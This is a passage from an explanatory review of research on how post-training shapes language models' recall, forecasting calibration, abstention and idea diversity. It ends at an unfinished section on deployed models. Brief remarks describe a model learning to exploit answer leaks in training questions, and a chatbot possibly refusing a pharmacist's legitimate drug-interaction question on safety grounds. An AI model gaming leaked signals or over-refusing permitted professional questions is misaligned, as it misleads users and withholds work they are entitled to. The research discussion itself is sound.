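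The same reasoning applies to losses. If a problem drops out of pass@256 after training, the model may still solve it once in several thousand attempts, so the drop doesn't prove the strong version of the worry, that the model has lost the ability. For a laboratory without the budget to run that many attempts, though, the effect would be much the same as if it had.

### Recalling facts the model could not state

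Factual recall is a useful comparison because reasoning alone can't produce most facts. If training improves recall of facts it didn't include, the model must have already stored them.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such stored facts in a test on medical codes. When asked directly what a code stood for, DeepSeek-V3 was right 54.1% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 77.8%. A prompt to work down through the classification, from chapter to group to single code, raised V3 to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%, closing most of the gap between them. But the two models differ in several stages of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

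In a controlled experiment, researchers took questions from PopQA, a set about people, works and places, and searched large text collections to estimate how often each question's subject appeared together with its answer. They trained two Qwen3 models on facts that never appeared in those collections, then tested them on facts that appeared often. The models had already got all the facts in both sets wrong three times. The two sets involved different kinds of relation, so a model couldn't do well in the test by learning, say, how to answer questions about birthplaces.

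Reinforcement learning on the rare facts raised accuracy on the common facts from 0% to 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and to 7.05% for the 30-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same rare facts raised it to 0.96% and 0.64%. The starting scores were zero only because the researchers had chosen questions that the models failed, so even without further training, the models might have got a few right on a fourth attempt. The low scores after supervised fine-tuning suggest that this effect was small.

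To find what caused the gain, Zhang and colleagues varied how they trained the smaller model. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had generated once, at the start, gave 2.40% accuracy. When the model generated new answers for each batch, accuracy rose to 9.62%, almost as high as with reinforcement learning. The gain therefore depended on generating new answers throughout training and learning from the correct ones, while penalizing wrong answers added little.

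### Does better recall carry over to other questions?

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on TriviaQA and tested it on other datasets. They scored responses leniently, counting one as right if the right answer appeared within a short span of it. The share of right answers rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. The change on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant.

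Exact-match scoring overstates the effect of the training. The share of TriviaQA responses that exactly matched a reference answer rose by 27.1 points, compared with 9.9 on the lenient measure. Much of that difference probably came from the model learning to give short answers. Its written reasoning grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and often the trained model just reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt therefore don't claim that its reasoning visibly improved.

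In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give short answers without written reasoning. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. The table shows average accuracy across the three models, as a percentage. The third column shows results for models that repeatedly generated answers and learned from the correct ones by supervised fine-tuning.

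| Dataset | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Learning from its own right answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the first three datasets, though ordinary supervised fine-tuning came close on PopQA. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues conclude that learning from wrong answers contributes a good deal. One possible reason for the disagreement is that their models in the third column generated new answers once per pass through the data, rather than for every batch.

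For questions that the models got wrong before reinforcement learning, the researchers also counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples from the original model. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning corrected the model's main answer in about 52% of cases where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and in 6% to 13% of cases where it had never appeared. The reinforcement learning hadn't covered any of these facts, so the original model must have stored at least some that it failed to produce in 128 attempts.

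The pass@k results were similar to those for mathematics. With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts, the gap was much smaller. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models overtook the trained ones, but here the original models didn't clearly do so. These results therefore provide little evidence that training made facts harder to recall.

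The most useful training questions were those that the original model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these alone produced 83% of the full gain on average, while the same number of questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. The model occasionally answered the hard questions correctly during training, and the algorithm reinforced those answers. On SimpleQA, where the models were right less than 6% of the time, this wasn't enough to improve accuracy.

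Training without a penalty for wrong answers also encourages guessing, so part of the 14-point rise on Natural Questions, though probably not all of it, may come from the model answering more often.

### What changes when abstaining earns more than an error

None of the rewards in these experiments is known to have made abstaining better than answering wrongly. Yue and colleagues rewarded only right answers in their mathematical runs. Cai and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as did Yang and colleagues. Ma and Hewitt gave 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a response that contained the right answer and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for bad formatting. In the card game, every hand had a solution, so a model had no good reason to abstain, whatever the penalty for a wrong equation.

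The results are therefore only indirect evidence about error penalties, but they do show that reinforcement learning can make a model lose some rare solutions even without such a penalty. If a model trained with a penalty solved fewer problems within 256 attempts, a researcher couldn't attribute the drop to the penalty without also testing a model trained the same way without one. The comparisons in earlier sections that isolated the reward for abstaining mostly used a single answer to each question, so they can't show whether a penalty causes such a drop.

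The recall experiments suggest that a penalty could do further harm by leaving the algorithm with fewer right answers to reinforce. Suppose the right answer to a question has a 1% chance of appearing in any one attempt. Yang and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each training question (five in each of eight passes), which gives about a 33% chance of at least one right answer. If a penalty had taught the model to abstain on 90% of its attempts at that question, the chance would fall to about 4%. The questions most affected would be the ones that contributed most to the gains in recall.

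Whether this happens in practice remains to be tested. The closest test is Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, in which a model trained with an error penalty could still solve most of the puzzles it had declined when it was asked again. But that model already solved most of the puzzles on its first attempt, so the result is weak evidence about answers that a model finds once in a hundred attempts.

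## Can training improve inference about events after the data ends?

Reinforcement learning can help a model recall facts it has already stored, but no model can have stored the result of an event that happens after its training data ends. Forecasting is therefore a clean test of extrapolation. A good forecast must come from patterns in older data and any recent news the model receives. Researchers can score most forecasts by waiting for the outcome.

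Waiting months to see whether forecasts come true is too slow for training, so researchers usually "backtest". They ask the model to forecast past events that occurred after its data ended. This works only if nothing in the model or the prompt gives away the outcome.

### How outcomes leak into a test

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In parametric leakage, the model's training data included the outcome. In feature leakage, the prompt or a search tool supplies information that nobody had on the date of the forecast.

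Parametric leakage is hard to rule out when a developer doesn't publish when the training data ends. Qwen3's developer hasn't published this date, and the model gives inconsistent dates when asked. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the model only on events after its parameters were released in April 2025.

Feature leakage can occur even when a search engine's results are limited by date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which one search result had the wrong date and another gave a clue to the outcome without stating it. The second result explained how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the search only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

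The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 collect questions that already have an answer, and one asks whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. The answer must be yes, since a "no" would not be certain until 2030. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by keeping only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

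*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes breaking a model's explanation into separate claims and finding out when each became known. In tests on stock rankings, basketball salaries and legal cases, strict time limits reduced accuracy most on the tasks that depended most on later information. The size of the drop indicates how much of the original score came from leakage.

### What retrieved news changes

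Giving a model news from before the forecast date changes what a test measures, though it doesn't leak the answer. Chandak and colleagues gave models up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the answer was known, which improved accuracy by 9–18%.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters was right 86–94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the eventual answer, and 26–33% of the time when it didn't. The gap probably arises partly because events are easier to predict once the press is discussing the right possibility. Even so, picking the most likely of several candidates named in the news takes less extrapolation than proposing one that no article mentions.

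The model also relied on false news. When the researchers added a misleading article to the prompt, the model's forecasts followed the article on 84% of 489 questions.

### Why normalised rewards produce extreme forecasts

Turtel and colleagues trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The model read news headlines and gave a probability, p, that the answer would be yes. Its reward was a form of the Brier reward, −(p − y)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

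This reward favours honest probabilities, but the standard training algorithm also divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which can reverse that incentive. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts of 90% and two of 100%.

| Outcome | Score for 90% | Score for 100% | Normalised, 90% | Normalised, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens (90% of cases) | −0.01 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
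| It doesn't (10% of cases) | −0.81 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Before normalisation, the honest forecast scores slightly better on average than a forecast of 100%, because the occasional large loss it avoids outweighs its frequent small ones. Normalisation makes small and large losses count equally, so training pushes the model towards forecasting 100%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the effect for questions with any number of possible outcomes. With normalised scores, training favours reporting a probability for each outcome k that is proportional to:

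q(k) ÷ (s(k) + ε)

Here q(k) is the outcome's actual probability given the model's evidence, s(k) is the standard deviation of the scores if that outcome happens, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. In the example, s is 0.005 if the event happens and 0.095 if it doesn't, so the favoured forecast is about 99.4% instead of 90%.

The formula is exact only for very large groups, and the favoured forecast shifts during training as the model's forecasts change. The distortion disappears when s is the same for every outcome. The distortion can also make forecasts too cautious, although exaggeration is more likely when the most probable outcomes have the smallest spread of scores. If training subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the spread, the honest probability is still the best one to report.

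In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of forecasts from the model given normalised training were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 100%. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. The model's reasoning put the chance at "extremely low, almost zero", but its forecast was exactly zero.

Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some responses switched between Chinese and English or broke into fragments. The researchers reduced these failures by penalizing gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that compares each score with a learned estimate and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

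The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. The two trained models learned from 100,000 additional, automatically generated questions. The ReMax result combines seven forecasts per question. Forecasting 50% for every question would give a squared error of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| Trained without the division | 0.192 | 5.4 |
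| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

The ReMax model forecast significantly better than o1, which was then a leading reasoning model and probably far larger. Combining seven forecasts may explain part of that advantage. Market prices were still much more accurate than any of the models. But in a simulation, betting on every question earned $52 with the ReMax forecasts and $39 with o1's, so the forecasts may have contained some information that the prices did not reflect.

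Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of normalisation by training the same model with and without it, using two different rewards that favour honest probabilities. With both rewards, normalisation made the model's probabilities steadily worse, but its top choice was right about as often as before. The model could still judge which outcome was most likely, and training had mainly distorted the confidence it reported.

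### When every forecast becomes 50%

Training on outcomes can also make a model's forecasts uninformative. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small Qwen models on past events and let them consult Wikipedia pages as they stood before each forecast. The models ended up answering 50% to every question.

Levy blames the noise in single outcomes. The right forecast for rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecast of 100% scores better whenever a six comes up. Training has to average over many events before calibrated forecasts score better. Levy later added that the experiments had used the standard normalisation, which weakens them as evidence about outcome-based training.

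Levy had more success training a model to predict current Polymarket prices than to predict outcomes. But a model trained on prices learns to reproduce other people's inferences, so this result is less relevant to whether outcomes can teach a model to make its own. Turtel and colleagues showed that training on outcomes alone can improve forecasts.

### Questions without a list of answers

A yes/no question gives the model a hypothesis to judge. Chandak and colleagues instead trained models on questions that require them to propose the answer, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Such questions also give a cleaner training signal, because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of yes/no questions right but rarely produces the right name.

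One language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer and chose the best of the rest. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote them, and a text search removed any that still contained the answer. The final set had 52,183 questions.

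Qwen3-8B became a better forecaster after training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, but a worse one after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways.

For each question, the model gave one answer and its confidence in it. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on a separate set of 207 questions: a reward for right answers only, the combined reward from RLCR (α = 1), and a version of the combined reward with an extra point for a right answer (α = 2). Rewarding only right answers left the model so badly calibrated that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence.

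The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses with α = 1, but in about 4% with α = 2, which also gave higher accuracy. This fits the earlier calculation that α = 1 gives a model almost no incentive to improve an unlikely answer, and supports Che and colleagues' advice to set α above 1.

The researchers used the second reward to train their final model, OpenForecaster8B, from Qwen3-8B. They tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that had supplied no training questions. OpenForecaster8B beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on their Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration. It also answered more questions correctly than Qwen3-235B, though several other large models were more accurate.

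The gain in accuracy varied widely. The same training data raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25 points, but Llama started from a poor score and had no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 22.4%.

Training on news events also improved OpenForecaster8B's calibration on questions unrelated to forecasting. Without retrieved text, it was better calibrated than Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA and on two collections of harder exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

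Its long-term forecasts were only somewhat more consistent with one another. Inconsistency fell by 15% overall on a measure based on whether a bettor could exploit contradictions between the forecasts. (This figure is from the paper's detailed results; its main text gives 44%.) However, inconsistency between the forecasts for an event and for its opposite rose by 46%.

### Better evidence or better judgement

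A model that searches for its own news can improve by finding better articles or by drawing better conclusions from them. Ye and colleagues' method, AlphaBet, trains both skills. They used it to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events. The model searched an archive that contained no news from after the forecast date, then gave a probability for every possible outcome. It forecast each event on several dates, and the final outcome determined the reward for every forecast.

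On 230 events from March to May 2026, training raised the share of forecasts whose top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5% and reduced the squared error from 0.731 to 0.626. This measure sums the errors for all possible outcomes, so it isn't comparable with Turtel and colleagues' figures. A version trained on only one date per event had a squared error of 0.668. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, when there was usually less evidence.

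To separate searching from judgement, the researchers saved the articles each model had found and gave them to both models, without letting either search further. The table shows the squared error.

| Articles supplied | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| From the original model's searches | 0.702 | 0.642 |
| From the trained model's searches | 0.686 | 0.628 |

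Better judgement lowered the error by about 0.06, and better articles by only about 0.015. The first row, where the models had no news, comes closest to testing what a model can infer from its training data alone. There the trained model did barely better than giving every outcome the same probability, which scored 0.771 on this benchmark, and the original model did worse than that. Training seems to have removed unjustified confidence without adding much foresight. The larger improvement with articles suggests that the model also learned to draw better conclusions from what it read.

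These gains may depend on how the model gets its news. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the news passages. When that model had to search for itself, its squared error was 0.765, worse than the original model's 0.731, though it improved on another benchmark, FutureX. It used search and its other tools an average of 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the original.

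### Reading a forecast from the model's internal activity

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a forecasting model's internal activity gives a better forecast than its written output. They trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the model's answer would turn out right. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had been trained to forecast with reinforcement learning on Chandak and colleagues' questions.

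The classifier's calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was about 93%, and 44% of the time when it was about 75%. But the classifier was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with a score of 75.6% compared with 75.8%. It corrected only the level of confidence, so adjusting the stated confidence directly, as *BAS* did for factual questions, might work as well.

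The result was different for GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers left unchanged. Its stated confidence had a ranking score of 69%, while a classifier reading its internal activity reached 78%. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about its forecasts that was missing from its stated confidence.

The researchers also made a larger version of the forecasting model answer without any written reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the model's answer without reasoning was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from its list of likely candidates, so a better way of reading its confidence couldn't have recovered it.

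### What an error penalty might have done

None of these studies trained a forecaster with an error penalty, but the scores suggest that such a model could stop answering altogether. Even after training on 20,000 questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 22.4% of the time. With an error penalty of 1, answering every question would score an average of 0.224 − 0.776, or about −0.55. That meets the first of Che and colleagues' conditions for a model to stop answering. Even if the model kept answering and applied the 50% threshold perfectly, it would withhold every answer less likely than that to be right.

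Under the reward Chandak and colleagues chose, an answer with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.24 more on average than "Unknown" if the model states that chance honestly. The model can keep proposing unlikely answers as long as it labels them as unlikely. Accuracy and calibration both improved in their experiments, which is good evidence that training can discourage false confidence without suppressing inferences beyond the data.

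The 50% forecasts and the "Unknown" answers show that rewarding honest probabilities isn't enough. The successful versions also avoided dividing by the standard deviation, and for open-ended questions they needed a substantial reward for correct answers. They also depended on having many known outcomes. News events provide these cheaply, but the laboratory would have to pay to test each hypothesis.

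## Does reducing hallucination also reduce new ideas?

Researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but a new scientific hypothesis may go untested for years. Until it is tested, nobody can be sure whether it is an insight or a plausible-sounding mistake. *Reframing Hallucination*, a position paper, argues that this makes standard accuracy measures a poor guide for scientific and creative work. These measures count every departure from established fact as an error, and rigidly minimising those errors would suppress the exploration that innovation requires.

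The argument would fail if training removed falsehoods without making a model's ideas less varied, or if it reduced their variety only by removing bad ideas.

### Rating ideas that nobody has tested

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, tried to separate useful hallucinations from useless ones. They wrote 100 open-ended tasks in ten fields, from quantum physics to social science, and collected ten responses to each from six models. Other language models rated the 6,000 responses from 1 to 5 for originality, value and feasibility. A response counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. It was "defective" if it contained factual errors, contradicted itself or seriously violated scientific principles, and neutral if it fit neither category. People checked the classifications.

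None of these ratings shows that an idea is true. A proposal for a new battery could score 5 for originality, 5 for value and 4 for feasibility and still fail in the laboratory. The scoring rule also doesn't require an intelligent hallucination to contain anything false, so a sound and original proposal could qualify. As an example of a valuable hallucination, the researchers cite "hallucinated" proteins that proved stable when other scientists tested them. But a design for a protein that doesn't exist yet isn't a false statement, because a model can propose one without claiming that it will work.

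The benchmark's overall score gives 0.6 points for an intelligent hallucination, 0.4 for a neutral response and nothing for a defective hallucination. Suppose a model can give either a neutral response or a bold idea, which the judges will rate as intelligent with probability p and otherwise as defective. The bold idea has the higher expected score only if 0.6p > 0.4, which means p must exceed two-thirds. An error penalty of 2 sets the same threshold. Even a benchmark designed to value creative hallucinations can therefore discourage ideas that will probably fail but that the laboratory from the earlier example would want to hear.

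Yang and colleagues varied the prompts, for example by setting stricter or looser constraints or adding retrieved documents. They found no simple relationship between the two kinds of hallucination, and reducing the defective kind didn't necessarily make responses less innovative. This suggests that a model can make fewer errors without producing fewer original ideas, but it doesn't show what happens when training penalises the errors.

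*Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) avoids ratings by asking questions with several correct answers and defining creativity as the variety among the correct ones. That works only if someone already knows the answers. For research, *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search for and combine information, warns that originality scores can't distinguish creative recombination from unfounded speculation. It suggests treating two kinds of novelty separately:

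- Deductive novelty is a conclusion that follows logically from known facts, such as the conclusion that City 50337 is Paris.
- Generative novelty is a new combination or perspective, such as a proposed explanation for the laboratory's result.

An error penalty mainly discourages a model from proposing new explanations, because it is rarely confident enough in an untested explanation to meet a high threshold for answering. The survey recommends stating testable claims in advance, with a plan for verifying them, and removing sources one at a time to see which ones a claim depends on. These checks help readers decide what to test without requiring the model to withhold everything uncertain.

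### Reducing hallucination without further training

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative. They tested three:

- In Chain of Verification (CoVe), the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) compares the predictions from the model's final layer with those from an earlier layer. It subtracts the earlier scores from the final ones, which favours words that became more likely as the model processed the text.
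- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds relevant documents to the prompt. Here it added the three best matches from a collection of coding tutorials, documentation and programs.

The researchers measured creativity on two benchmarks. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems and forbids more and more of the usual techniques. It measures divergent creativity, the ability to produce different ideas, as the share of techniques in a model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. CS4 requires stories that satisfy 7 to 39 constraints, and it measures diversity by how rarely a story repeats sequences of two to four words.

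The table shows the approximate percentage change in these scores compared with the same model without the method. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, but the story test covered only the three named in the last column.

| Method | NeoCoder | CS4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Llama 1B up to +12.5; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B +2 to +4; Mistral 7B −3 to +2 | Llama 1B and 8B +5 to +8; Mistral 7B +2 |
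| DoLa | Llama 1B −2.5 to −1; Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen-Coder 7B −1 to −0.5; Mistral 7B −2.5 to +3 | Llama 1B down to −8; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B −3 to −2 |
| RAG | From −5 (Llama 8B) to +3 (Llama 70B) | Not tested |

CoVe mostly increased divergent creativity, DoLa mostly reduced it, and RAG had no consistent effect. Most changes were small. If 20% of a model's techniques were new, a 4% rise would take that to 20.8% and a 1% fall to 19.8%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smallest changes could be due to chance.

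The scores are also only loosely related to good ideas. NeoCoder's divergent score counts unusual techniques even in programs that don't work. The researchers separately measured how often programs both worked and obeyed all the constraints, and none of the methods changed that rate much. They didn't measure hallucination on these tasks, so the results can't be used to compare each method's gain in accuracy with its effect on creativity. They describe programming and storytelling as only a proxy for forming scientific hypotheses.

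A further experiment suggests that DoLa reduces creativity because of how it works, not because greater accuracy itself makes models less creative. Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its program would be creative. Activity in the early layers, whose predictions DoLa subtracts, predicted this best. When the researchers strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened the five least associated with it, divergent creativity rose and the share of programs that worked and met the constraints did not fall.

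All three methods act while the model produces an answer and leave its parameters unchanged, so they aren't post-training. The study therefore can't show whether penalising errors in post-training would make a model less creative. CoVe is still a useful counterexample to the general claim that reducing hallucination also reduces new ideas, because it makes a model look for its own mistakes and seems to have made the output of most of the models tested more varied.

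### Less variety after training on human feedback

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled study of post-training and variety. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference training described in the first section. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.

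The test of generalisation was to summarise news articles instead of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model trained with RLHF did better than the fine-tuned one on both kinds of text, although both models did worse on the news articles. In a separate test of following instructions, the RLHF model's advantage was clearest on the least familiar instructions, which required several steps in sequence.

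To test variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries from the RLHF model were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from the fine-tuned model. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Pulling the RLHF model more strongly towards the fine-tuned one lowered both quality and variety.

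This result gives only limited support to the worry about new ideas. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, not with the base model. They found no meaningful loss of variety in initial tests on instruction following, though they suspected that their measures didn't suit longer responses. A summary also has to stay close to its source, so 16 similar summaries may be an improvement.

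### Base models and their post-trained versions

More recent studies also test the base model. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks that reward unpredictable output, such as choosing random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and writing creatively. Base models consistently did better than their post-trained versions, which chose the number 7 too often, were almost fully predictable in some game positions and produced writing that was pleasant rather than original. But these tasks don't measure discovery, because a model can be unpredictable without having good ideas.

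Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through each stage of training Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies after every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. "Think" is a version trained to write out its reasoning, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" had only reinforcement learning.

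| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

The largest losses of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't penalise falsehoods. Think learned from about 2.3 million responses written by only two other models, which probably explains why its answers became so similar. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from responses from more varied sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Discouraging hallucination therefore can't have caused most of the narrowing in these models, although preference training may have contributed some if raters disliked false statements.

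Prompting may not reverse the loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without written reasoning, accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks, but variety generally didn't recover. They conclude that the loss came from changes training had made to the models' parameters, not from the answer format. They tested only this change of format, so asking for several different answers might have worked better.

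The study also found that, on creative writing prompts, the variety of Think's phrasing more than tripled while the variety of meaning fell by 63%. Its stories used different words to express similar content, so a count of repeated phrases, like the one in CS4, could miss the loss entirely. A language model acting as judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

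*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models produced less varied outputs than smaller ones after post-training, but not before it. Variety also fell as the number of post-training examples rose. This is probably because larger models, and models trained on more examples, match the post-training data more closely and move further from the broader range they learned in pre-training. The paper's alternative training method reversed both trends, so post-training does not have to reduce variety in this way.

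### Do the missing ideas include good ones?

Suppose a model proposes 16 different explanations for the laboratory's result. Four each have a 10% chance of being right, the other twelve have no chance, and at most one explanation can be right. As before, a right explanation is worth 100 units and each check costs 5. The table compares this model with two possible versions after post-training.

| Explanations proposed | Chance that one is right | Average gain from checking all | Average gain from checking only the promising ones |
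|---|---|---|---|
| 16, of which 4 are promising | 40% | −40 | 20 |
| 4, all promising | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| 2, both promising | 20% | 10 | 10 |

Losing the twelve bad explanations does no harm and saves the laboratory from having to recognise them, but losing two promising ones as well halves the chance of finding the right explanation. Even so, a laboratory that can't tell which explanations are promising would do better with the third model than with the first. Variety is therefore most useful to people who can easily discard bad ideas.

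In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among acceptable outputs. They gave models 108 descriptions of a program's input and, for each one, let the models write any program that used that input. A program was acceptable if it ran on every test input without errors and always returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all the tests, even if their code differed.

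Preference-trained models often seemed less varied on measures that ignored quality, but they produced more distinct acceptable programs than base or fine-tuned models. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which 4 run, and all 4 do different things. A preference-trained model writes 16, of which 14 run, and these do 8 different things. Its working programs are less varied, but it has produced twice as many distinct ones. In the real models, too, the rise in acceptable programs outweighed the loss of variety among them. Preference-trained models also did better on a similar measure for creative writing.

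The programming result is imperfect evidence about discovery. The paper's formula counts a working program and a failed one as different, so a model that wrote the same working program in half of its 16 attempts and failed in the rest would still score 53%. A program that runs has also passed a much lower bar than a hypothesis that turns out to be true. Finally, the preference-trained model's 8 programs might not include the 4 that the base model found, and one of those 4 might have been the most useful.

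Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. When they compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of basic programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. For grade-school mathematics, the narrowing did little practical harm, since every version solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Think was also far more reliable than the base model, answering correctly in 93% of single attempts compared with 56%.

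On harder problems, training can remove useful solutions. Yue and colleagues found this in mathematics, although the training they studied had no error penalty. Finding a new hypothesis is probably more like solving those hard problems than like doing grade-school mathematics, because good hypotheses are rare and a model may need many attempts to find one.

Results on original writing are more favourable to post-training. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) measures novelty by combining the originality of a text's word sequences with the text's quality. On average, the post-trained version of OLMo-7B scored higher than the base model on both originality and quality. On CoPoet, a poetry task close to the model's training format, the post-trained version also beat the dataset's own baseline. On MacGyver, a set of practical problems that require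 creative solutions and are unlike most post-training tasks, it beat the base model but fell far short of the dataset's baseline.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a reason to think the missing hypotheses could be the most valuable. The people who rate responses during preference training have often read the same literature the model learned from. They may prefer hypotheses that fit the consensus, and training then makes the model less likely to propose ones that challenge it. A second model trained on the first one's output can inherit the same narrowness.

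This is an argument, not a measurement, and it concerns raters' preferences more than penalties for false statements. A rater could reject a true but unusual hypothesis that would score well under a reward based on experimental results. To test the effect of an error penalty, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without. They could then ask both to explain results that scientists explained only after the models' training data ended, and count how often each model's proposals included the right explanation.

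## How do deployed models choose between guessing and declining?

Isolating the effect of an error penalty requires comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the penalty and one without, but users of a commercial model have only one version. They usually can't find out how the developer scored wrong answers and abstentions in training, and can only observe which questions the model answers, which it declines and how often it is right. Some of the published figures also come from the developers.

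### Abstention or safety refusal?

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether two drugs that nobody has tested together are likely to interact, and it replies, "I can't say whether that combination is safe." The model may have abstained because the evidence was too weak. Or it may have inferred a likely interaction but withheld it because it was trained to treat questions about dangerous drug combinations as harmful, which would be a safety refusal.

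If the pharmacist mistakes a safety refusal for an abstention, she may conclude that existing knowledge gives no hint of an interaction. If she makes the opposite mistake, she may waste time explaining her profession to a model that can't give a useful answer. To tell the two apart, she could ask for the model's best guess with a percentage. A model that had abstained would probably give one, while a model that had refused on safety grounds would probably decline again, though neither response would be conclusive.

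### OpenAI's comparison of two models

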